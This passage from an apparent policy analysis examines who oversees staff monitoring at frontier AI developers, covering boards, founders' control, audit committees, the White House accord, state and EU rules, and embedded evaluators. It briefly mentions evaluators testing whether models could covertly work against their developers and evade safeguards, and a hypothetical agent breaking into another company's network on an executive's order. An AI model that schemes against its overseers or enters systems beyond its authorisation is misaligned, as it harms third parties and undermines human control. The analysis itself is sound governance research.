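Some restrictions on auditors' access are justified, since an auditor who can copy model weights could steal them. Gomez and colleagues suggest a clean room, where auditors can read sensitive material on isolated computers but cannot take it away, and where the system logs everything they do. The audit committee or an outside custodian should hold those logs, because a security team that could read them would know which closed cases the auditor was looking at.

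Auditors can sometimes work without direct access. When METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on interviews and the company's written answers. This can work well when the company wants to find its own mistakes, but it is a poor way to investigate an executive, who may be the person approving the answers.

### Auditing the insider-threat programme

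Gomez and colleagues give sample tests for a developer's controls, such as reviewing attacks that the company detected and blocked, or checking that each incident led to a proper response. In one of their invented findings, the company had deleted important records under its normal retention rules before anyone could investigate. Tests like these can be adapted to an insider-threat programme:

| Part of the programme | What the auditor does | Problem it could reveal |
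|---|---|---|
| Alert rules | Runs the rules on the raw log without any exemptions and compares the results with the alerts that analysts received | Accounts that nobody monitors |
| Detection | Copies a dummy file from a test account with the same settings as an executive's | An alert that never reaches an analyst |
| Tips | Compares complaints to human resources and the board with the list of cases | Tips about senior people that went nowhere |
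| Opened inquiries | Compares each search with the written grounds for it | An inquiry that grew until it found something |
| Closed alerts | Checks the recorded explanation against work orders and door records | Excuses that analysts accepted without checking |
| Penalties | Compares the outcomes of similar breaches | Lenient treatment of an executive's allies |

Alerts closed without an inquiry deserve at least as much of the auditor's attention as the inquiries, because a blinded programme may contain no bad inquiries. Suppose the programme produces 600 alerts in a year. Analysts open inquiries into fifteen and close the other 585, six of them improperly. The auditor has time to read all fifteen inquiry files and 60 of the closed alerts. A random sample of 60 would have only about a 48% chance of including any of the six improperly closed alerts.

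He can do much better by reading every closed alert about senior staff. Suppose there are 20 of these, and they include all six improper closures. If he reads those 20 and another 40 chosen at random, he still reads 60 alerts but is certain to see all six. He also needs the work orders and door records, because he may not recognise what is wrong with the six, especially if the explanations are plausible.

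The auditor should draw the sample himself from the original alert records. If the security team supplies the list, it can leave out cases it doesn't want him to see. A tamper-evident log would let him confirm that the number of alerts on the list matches the number the system created.

The auditor can look for misuse by checking how many of the fifteen inquiries concerned people who had recently complained. Suppose 2% of staff raised a formal concern that year. If inquiries fell on staff at random, the expected number of complainants among the fifteen would be 0.3, and the chance of three or more would be about 0.3%. If there were three, the auditor would have good reason to read those files first and find out who asked for each inquiry. Three would not prove retaliation, because staff who work on dangerous models may raise more concerns and also handle more sensitive files, so they may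 set off more alerts.

These files contain private information about people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. For much of the work, the auditor needs to know only each person's seniority and whether they had made a complaint. Someone outside the security team could replace the names with numbers and reveal a name only where a file raised a specific concern.

A chief audit executive who also helps to run the insider-threat programme could not lead the audit of it. The IIA's standards require the company to obtain assurance another way, such as from an outside provider that reports independently to the board. If their role in the programme is temporary, an independent third party must provide that assurance during the assignment and for twelve months afterwards. A small developer might want to give one trusted person both jobs, but it would then have to find someone else to check that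 person's work.

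## Boards, trusts and controlling owners

Reporting directly to the board protects an auditor only if the directors can act against the chief executive. If he chooses them, can replace them or decides what they read, the auditor in effect still reports to him.

### How directors gain and lose their seats

Shareholders of an American company usually elect its directors once a year, from candidates picked by a committee of the existing board. The directors appoint the chief executive and can dismiss him by majority vote. Under the law of Delaware, where most large AI developers are incorporated, whoever holds most of the shareholder votes can normally remove a director at any time without giving a reason, so a chief executive with that majority can replace the board that oversees him.

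An independent director is a board member without employment or other material ties to the company. Under the Nasdaq stock exchange's rules, a director is not independent if, in the past three years, she has worked for the company, had a close relative among its executives or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months, apart from board fees. The board must also decide that she has no other relationship that would interfere with her judgement. The specific tests are good at identifying financial and family ties, but a long friendship with the chief executive disqualifies her only if the board decides it would interfere.

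Even a fully independent director sees very little of the company firsthand. Suppose she spends 250 hours a year on a company whose 5,000 staff work 10 million. The chief executive usually proposes the agenda for board meetings, his staff write the papers, and the executives who ran a project present it. If nobody mentions that the chief executive's account is exempt from download alerts, she has no reason to ask about it. She could call a security analyst, but that may look like going behind his back, and the analyst may be afraid to answer.

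### Who can dismiss whom

The five leading American developers have very different owners. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and xAI has belonged to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, since February 2026.

| Developer | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can dismiss the directors | Committee that could receive reports on staff monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
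| Anthropic | The board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for four of the seven; for the other three, mainly the founders | The audit committee or the safety and risk committee |
| Alphabet | The board | Shareholders, among whom Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes | The audit committee, or the risk and compliance committee that Alphabet agreed to create in a 2025 legal settlement |
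| Meta | The board, on paper | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | The audit and risk oversight committee |
| SpaceX | In effect, only Musk | In effect, Musk | The audit committee |

None of the five appears to have said publicly that a board committee reads reports on staff monitoring, so the last column is a guess based on what each committee generally does.

Musk has the firmest control over his company. SpaceX told investors that only holders of its Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chair or director (Wang and Binnie, 2026, *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*). Before the company listed, Musk held around 94% of these shares, which carry ten votes each, and about 85% of all votes, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Wang and Binnie that restricting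 removal in this way is uncommon. Boards can usually remove a chief executive, and a controlling owner relies on being able to replace the board.

If an audit committee at SpaceX found that Musk had switched off a log, the directors could object, resign or tell a regulator, but they could not remove him. Shareholders could do little more. SpaceX's legal home is Texas, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Mint describes a provision of Texas law that blocks lawsuits by shareholders who together own less than 3% of the stock. At the $1.77 trillion valuation of SpaceX's share offering, a 3% stake is worth about $53 billion. At Tesla, Musk's car company, an investor with nine shares won a case that cancelled Musk's pay package, although he got it back on appeal. Musk said in 2025 that he wanted enough control to steer Tesla well, but that it should still be possible to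 remove him "if I go crazy".

Meta's directors could act on an auditor's report and dismiss Zuckerberg, who is both chair and chief executive. He could then use his votes to replace them with people who would reappoint him. Shareholders have recently challenged a change to Meta's share structure that is meant to preserve his control, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

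Alphabet separates ownership from command a little better, because neither of its controlling founders is chief executive. An auditor with a finding about the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could take it to the founders, who do not depend on him. The auditor would be in a much weaker position if the finding were about Sergey Brin, one of the founders, who has worked on Google's AI models in recent years.

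#### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form allows directors to consider the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That majority is currently four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

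The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it can only act through the directors it elects. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, hold two of the seven seats. If both opposed his dismissal, four of the other five directors would have to vote for it. Daniela Amodei also chairs the board, which supervises the chief executive, while working for him as president.

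The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so Dario Amodei needs the support of three of the other six. At SpaceX, by contrast, Musk does not need anyone else's support. If Anthropic's founders cannot reach a majority, their votes generally follow those of the public shareholders, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

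The founders' share was also added late. The Legal 500 compared seven drafts of the filing and found that the first gave control to the trust alone. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's power ultimately depends on whether the staff would side with it against the founders.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* lists Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, among the trust's members. Such people may be more useful than AI researchers for overseeing staff monitoring, since the questions are mostly about conflicts of interest and the handling of evidence. But the trust has no authority over daily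 management, and it is unclear whether an internal auditor could take a complaint to it.

The founders' control is not permanent. If fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms. The longer terms would protect directors whether they had backed an auditor or stopped asking questions.

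#### OpenAI's two boards

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its non-profit foundation appoints all the directors of the operating company and can remove them. The foundation's board fills its own vacancies, so no shareholder can take over the foundation. But when the structure took effect, nearly the same people sat on both boards, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, so in practice the foundation's directors largely had the power to remove only themselves.

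OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and can stop a model's release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, had no seat on the company's board under the new structure, which gave him some distance from management. Altman was a member when OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 and left it that September. The committee would be a natural place to send reports on insider threats, though its public work has concerned models.

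### What a stock-market listing requires

SpaceX listed in June 2026 and Anthropic on 19 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a registration statement, though companies can first file one confidentially.

A federal rule adopted after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s requires every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent, and even a controlling owner cannot opt out. A newly listed company has a year to comply fully. Members may not accept consulting fees from the company. The committee appoints, pays and oversees the external auditor of the accounts, can hire its own lawyers and decides how much money it needs for them. It must also set up a way for employees to complain anonymously about accounting and auditing. Unless the company widened that channel, an analyst could not count on it to report that the chief executive had told them to search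 a critic's messages.

Nasdaq makes other protections optional for a "controlled company", in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees for pay and nominations. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles nominations. Although the trust was designed to keep the board independent, its power has allowed the company to relax one of the usual rules on independence.

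The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function, which the company may outsource, and requires the audit committee to meet the internal auditors separately from management. Nasdaq does not require internal audit. It proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected to the cost. Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta are all listed on Nasdaq, so the exchange's rules would not stop their chief executives from closing an internal audit department. Neither exchange requires internal auditors to look at access to model weights or at leak inquiries.

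Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. If internal auditors found that a senior person's account was exempt from monitoring, they could take it to the audit committee as a failed control or to the safety committee as a threat to the weights. The company should decide in advance which committee will handle such findings, since otherwise each might assume the other was dealing with them.

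### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it had dismissed Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". At the time, OpenAI was fully controlled by a non-profit whose directors answered to no shareholders, so on paper they had as much freedom to act as almost any board has had.

OpenAI's board had six members. Two of them, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chair, ran the company. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and the three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, voted to dismiss Altman. They gave no public examples of the conduct that led to their decision. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the dismissal shortly before the public did.

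Toner gave examples six months later on the TED AI Show podcast. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, answered that a review had found that safety concerns did not prompt the dismissal.

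Much of what the outside directors knew had come from two executives. Testifying in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever described a 52-page memo about Altman that he had sent to the three outside directors. Much of its evidence was screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had sent it in a disappearing email, and he had kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He conceded that he had not checked some of the claims with the people concerned, and he called the board's process rushed.

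Brockman resigned in protest at Altman's removal, and Microsoft offered both men jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Many employees were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Sutskever also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the removal. Late on 21 November, within five days of the removal, the company announced that Altman would return under a new board of Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

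Taylor and Summers then oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the report. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not concerns about safety, security, finances or the pace of development. It found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

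Those findings deserve some weight, because the lawyers saw far more evidence than the old board had. But the two directors who oversaw the lawyers' review had joined under the agreement that brought Altman back, and outsiders cannot check the summary against the report. A breakdown of trust is also compatible with Toner's account, since directors who believe a chief executive has misled them will stop trusting him.

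After the review, Altman returned to the board and three outside directors joined it. OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines and a stricter policy on conflicts of interest, and set up an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors. The hotline would have been a more regular way for Murati's screenshots to reach the board, but it would not have given the directors anyone to check them.

That was probably the old board's greatest weakness. Several of the disputed points could be checked against records. Legal documents would show who owned the startup fund, board papers would show whether anyone had disclosed it, and release records would show which safety steps the company had taken. An internal auditor could have established all this in a few weeks, put the findings to Altman and recorded his answers. The directors would then have known whether they had a case.

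It is less certain that good documentation would have kept Altman out. The directors could dismiss him, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff or pay for its computing power without Microsoft. Employees might have listened to specific, documented findings, but many had money at stake and knew Altman much better than they knew the board. With sound evidence, the directors could also have taken steps short of dismissal that would not have required the staff to choose sides, such as requiring regular disclosures from Altman or putting the startup fund under someone else's control.

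### Reasons to keep command in one place

There are good arguments for letting whoever runs a developer run its monitors as well, and the 2023 episode also supports this view. Four people with limited information nearly destroyed a successful company over a weekend, and a chief executive with secure control would have prevented that.

Speed is one reason to put security staff and network engineers under the same chain of command. A theft of model weights may involve the network, the building, the cloud provider and the police within the same hour, and someone has to be able to direct everyone dealing with them. If the security team answers to a committee and the network engineers answer to the chief executive, they may spend that hour working out who is in charge.

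Putting one person in charge also makes it easier to assign blame. Suppose the head of security asks to search an engineer's files, a director refuses, and the engineer leaves with a copy of the weights. The director can say that the evidence was weak, the head of security can say that she had no authority to go ahead, and both may be right. If the chief executive had been in charge throughout, the board would know who was responsible.

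Secrets are easier to keep in a small group. Outside directors usually have other jobs, and they read their papers on trains and in other companies' offices. Narasimhan, for example, runs one of the world's largest drug companies. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to reach a director's assistant than an analyst inside a guarded building.

Founders also have more to lose than anyone they might hire to monitor them. According to Financial Express, Dario Amodei held about 245 million Anthropic shares, including some options, at the end of September 2026. They were worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A theft that cut the share price by a tenth would cost him about $2 billion, while an outside director might lose little more than fees and some reputation. A founder with secure control can also resist investors who want to spend less on security. Musk made a related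 argument at Tesla, where he wanted more votes before building up its AI work because he feared that activist investors would take over the company.

These arguments are strongest when the suspect is an engineer or a spy. The chief executive then shares the company's interests, and his wealth gives him a strong reason to find the thief. When he is the suspect, his $20 billion stake gives him a reason to keep his misconduct from the board, since he would lose $2 billion if the news also cut the share price by a tenth. His clear responsibility doesn't help either, because nobody can hold him responsible for something they never learn about.

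Speed also matters less in such a case, because checking whether an executive has exempted his own account may take weeks without harming anyone, provided the logs are safe. Secrecy is still a fair concern, but it is a reason to tell three directors instead of twelve.

### A committee that can find things out for itself

A committee of independent directors could take over the few monitoring decisions in which the chief executive has a conflict of interest and leave the rest to him. It would need its own way to gather evidence. OpenAI's outside directors had the votes to dismiss Altman but relied on his colleagues for their evidence.

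Such a committee would need:

- two or three investigators of its own, at least one of whom can read a log without help from the security team
- a budget that the board sets for the whole year and that management cannot cut
- a lawyer who does no other work for the company or its executives
- direct access to the logs of executive accounts and to the outside custodian's reports
- the final say on the chief audit executive's appointment, pay and dismissal.

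Money is not a serious obstacle. Assuming a generous $500,000 each, four staff would cost $2 million a year. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $2 million every sixteen minutes.

It is important for directors to have their own lawyer, and the cost is small. The company's chief lawyer has the company as her client but takes daily instructions from the chief executive. If directors ask her whether they may read his messages, she has to advise them about someone who can dismiss her. Audit committees of listed companies can already hire their own counsel, so it might be simplest to have the audit committee oversee staff monitoring too. However, its members are often accountants and retired finance chiefs, and they already have a lot to read. A separate committee would have more time, but a controlling owner could abolish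 it unless the company's charter prevented this.

Directors can also misuse investigators. A director who wanted a friend to become chief executive could have the committee's staff search the current chief executive's messages for anything embarrassing. The committee should have to record the grounds for an inquiry before it begins, as the security team does, and log its searches where the whole board can see them. It should also hear the chief executive's answer before acting on a finding, unless he might destroy evidence.

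None of this removes the controlling owner's power. Zuckerberg could vote out a whole committee that displeased him, and Musk could do the same at SpaceX, but the removal would be public and would alert investors, journalists and regulators that something might be wrong. A listed American company must announce a director's departure within four business days and, if the director resigned over a disagreement about how the company operates, describe the disagreement. The directors could also require their lawyer to keep a copy of the evidence in any open inquiry, so that replacing them would not make it disappear.

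## Outside auditors, legal duties and the White House accord

The main advantage of external auditors and evaluators, who test a company's controls or models, is that they work for another organisation. A controlling owner can replace a board committee but cannot dismiss them from their jobs, although their employer may lose a client if the chief executive dislikes the findings.

Suppose the chief executive's account has been exempt from download alerts for months. Whether an outside auditor finds the exemption and reports it fully depends largely on the auditor's contract. If the contract covers only tests of models, the auditor may never see the alert rules. If the chief executive chose and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to describe the exemption as a minor lapse. The head of security may be the only person who receives the report, and if publication needs the company's consent,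 people outside the company may never learn that the report exists.

One bad term in an audit agreement can cancel several good ones. An auditor who has complete access but reports only to the chief executive gives that executive a list of the gaps others might find. If the company picks which documents the auditor sees, even an auditor who can publish anything may end up reassuring the public about a company with serious problems.

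The right to publish matters most where the board cannot remove the chief executive, as at SpaceX, because a published finding would also reach investors and prosecutors. A company can reasonably want some limits, because describing an unrepaired gap could help a thief. Delaying publication by a few weeks for repairs would solve most of that problem. The auditor could also report that a senior account went unmonitored without explaining how.

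### The accord's four layers

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It sets out four layers of checks. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text of each. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates, according to a White House statement that CNA reported.

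| Layer | What each company agreed to | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
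| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess the same things | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that someone fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The order of these dates could weaken the auditors. The companies agreed to hire them a month before the minimum standards were due, so an auditor might have to agree on the scope of the work before knowing what to test against. The board committee also did not have to meet until January, so executives could choose the first auditor without the committee, unless a company gave the job to an existing one, such as Anthropic's safety and risk committee.

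The reporting line is the accord's most useful part for separating audit from command. The committee receives reports from the internal and external auditors and from the people who run the controls, which gives all of them a route around the chief executive. But the accord does not settle who appoints or dismisses the head of the internal team, or whether the chief executive may edit a report before the committee sees it.

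All four layers concern the behaviour of models. The internal team, the auditor and the committee check the controls on models, and the accord does not mention staff access logs, insider-threat programmes or leak inquiries. A company could therefore keep every promise in the accord while exempting its chief executive's account from every alert. The accord also does not limit the use of monitoring records against employees.

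Some overlap is likely in practice. A record of what an AI agent did may also show who gave it instructions, so a team investigating why an agent entered another company's network could discover that an executive had told it to. The accord may not cover such a case, because it is about models that access systems in "unintended ways", and an agent that follows an executive's order is doing what the executive intended.

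The accord creates no penalties. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump called it "morally binding" but that it carries no legal weight. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break public promises. That would help only with promises a company has made, and the accord contains none about monitoring executives.

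Congress or a regulator could add them later, and the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to write the four layers into law. The Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That would be around 1 February 2027, a day after the accord's January deadline.

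### Independence without a definition

The accord requires an independent auditor but doesn't define "independent". The National Law Review points out that it also sets no qualifications for auditors, no testing methods and no duty to publish results. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope, keep the report private and still claim to have done what it promised.

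Some of the criticism comes from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), whose company Schellman sells accredited assurance on AI, argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that rules would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

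Both firms could gain customers if the government required accredited auditors, while non-profit evaluators might struggle to qualify. Still, the concern about price is plausible. If a developer needs only a signed report, a firm that spends three months testing alert rules will find it hard to compete with one that spends three weeks reading policies. Audit firms are also not alone in making the point about independence, since the National Law Review's analysis identifies the missing independence rules as the accord's main weakness.

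The Cato Institute sees an advantage in letting companies choose auditors without a government licence, because licensing brings its own problems. There is some evidence for this worry in Eastland's report that administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to the work, partly because many reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters try to calculate how to do the most good and generally favour slowing AI down. Officials who disliked those views could use licensing to keep such reviewers out, which would shift the choice of auditor from chief executives to politicians with their own preferences.

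Strict rules could also leave too few auditors to choose from. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission relaxed some of its independence rules for financial auditors. Its then chairman, Jay Clayton, who now heads the Super Intelligence Force, defended the change in *Promoting An Effective Auditor Independence Framework* (2020). He accepted that even the appearance of improper influence can undermine confidence, but thought the old rules had restricted companies' choice of auditor in some cases. Far fewer people can audit a frontier developer than can audit a company's finances, and METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

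Evaluators also need funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field lacks a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). A shared fund might help. If every developer paid into it in proportion to revenue, and the fund assigned the auditors, no chief executive could punish an auditor for a finding by cutting its fee. The fund's managers would then need protection from the companies that financed it.

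Until something like that exists, developers set their own tests of independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. One of Anthropic's evaluators belongs to Accenture, a consulting firm that announced a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. The partnership may make little difference to a firm as large as Accenture, but Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and so decides whether such a tie compromises their independence.

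### What laws and codes require

Several laws, bills and codes also deal with governance at AI developers. Most call for a company to assign responsibility to someone, but few require that person to be independent of management.

| Measure | Main duty that bears on staff oversight | Independence from management |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and auditing risk; protect models against insiders | Partial |
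| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal governance and the security of weights | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, apparently with outside audits | Required of the auditor only |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | None; a company could volunteer for certification | Required of the certifying body |
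| California's AB 1405, as the Assembly passed it | None for developers; auditors would register with the state | Concerns the auditors' conduct |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to separating oversight from command. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

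Under Commitment 8 of that chapter, signatories allocate responsibility for "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The code presumes that a company has complied if it takes certain steps, which include having a board committee or another independent body oversee how it handles these risks. A senior executive, who may not also run research or product development, supports and monitors the work. Someone such as a chief audit executive provides assurance, backed by an internal audit function or an equivalent.

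Keeping the risk executive out of research and product development removes one serious conflict of interest. But that executive can still report to the chief executive, who may care about release dates as much as the research and product teams do. Commitment 8 also does not specify who can dismiss the head of audit, a power the IIA's standards reserve for the board. Since the commitment is about risks from models, a company could give its auditors no role in leak inquiries.

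Under the code's security measures, signatories have to name insiders among the threats they defend against. They also run background checks on staff who could reach unreleased weights, train employees to recognise insider threats and regularly review who has access. These measures formally apply to executives with access to the weights as well as to engineers, but the security team that applies them may work for one of those executives, and the code does not require anyone outside the company to hold a copy of the logs.

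The AI Act's duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines are for breaking the Act, since the code is voluntary.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes its internal governance practices, its approach to using third parties to assess risks, and how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties".

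Those last words include executives, but a transfer is a breach only if it is unauthorised, and the chief executive may be the one who authorises it. A company can also choose its own governance practices. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement.

SB 53's ban on false statements may prove more useful. If a company stated in its framework that it logs all access to its weights, but the chief executive had exempted himself, the company could be liable for misleading the public. The law also requires a channel for anonymous reports. Their contents go to officers and directors every quarter, but not to anyone a report accuses, which gives the channel a small degree of separation from executive command.

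California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At its rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in that much in about eight minutes, whereas 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. A California penalty would matter to such a company mainly because of the publicity and the evidence that came out in the case.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Officials there would not depend on any chief executive for their jobs, but the Act does not make a company's own monitors independent of its chief executive.

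Illinois's SB 315 appears to go further by adding outside audits to similar duties. An audit requirement would make it harder for a chief executive to avoid scrutiny altogether. It would do much less to prevent the capture of staff monitoring if he could choose the auditor and the audits covered only the company's published promises about models.

Two California bills concern the auditors themselves. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state designate private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. The state could withdraw the designation of any body that lost its independence from the industry. AB 1405, as passed by the state Assembly in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency from January 2027 before carrying out audits that state law requires.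 The agency would also take complaints about auditors' misconduct. This could make it harder for a chief executive to hire a firm with a record of writing whatever its clients wanted.

### From scheduled audits to desks inside the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes giving outside auditors much deeper access than a yearly visit, where they see what the company has prepared. It defines an audit as a third party's rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices, using information that is not public. It sets out four levels of assurance, from audits of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

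The top level of audit matters most for guarding against the capture of monitors, because at the lower levels an auditor has to take more of the company's evidence on trust. That is reasonable when everyone wants to find the fault in a model, but if the chief executive is the suspect, the evidence may come from his subordinates.

Developers have since promised to let evaluators work inside their offices. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, but the two companies then agreed to rather different terms.

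Six METR employees at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

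OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describe what each organisation will do and some of the limits.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Work | Limits or other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview and can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
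| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training and help to debug them | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish |

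None of the four is assigned to examine how OpenAI monitors its employees. METR's work on monitoring is about models. Goodfire's role also shows how evaluation can overlap with consulting, because a firm that helps improve a model's alignment may later have to judge the results of its own advice.

Several observers think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

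#### Whom evaluators may talk to

The rules on interviews could matter more than access to models if an evaluator ever came across a captured security team. Suppose an analyst at OpenAI had been ordered to ignore alerts about a senior executive and wanted to tell someone outside the company. If she approached Apollo's evaluators and was not on the approved list, they would have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, according to NPR. The company would then know she had come forward. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but such a request would also draw attention to her.

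Employees may hesitate even without such a rule. Two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed say they were fired for their contact with outside evaluators, which the company disputes. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote on X that former colleagues feared their phones would be searched for messages to third parties, CNBC reported. If staff share these fears, evaluators who rely on frank interviews will have trouble getting them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

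Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also criticised OpenAI for giving no evaluator access to its internal Slack messages. Those messages might reveal that an inquiry had started with an executive's complaint about a critic, but they would also show outsiders a great deal of private conversation. Evaluators could instead ask for the messages connected with a particular inquiry, and a director outside the chief executive's control could decide any dispute.

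#### What METR cannot see at Anthropic

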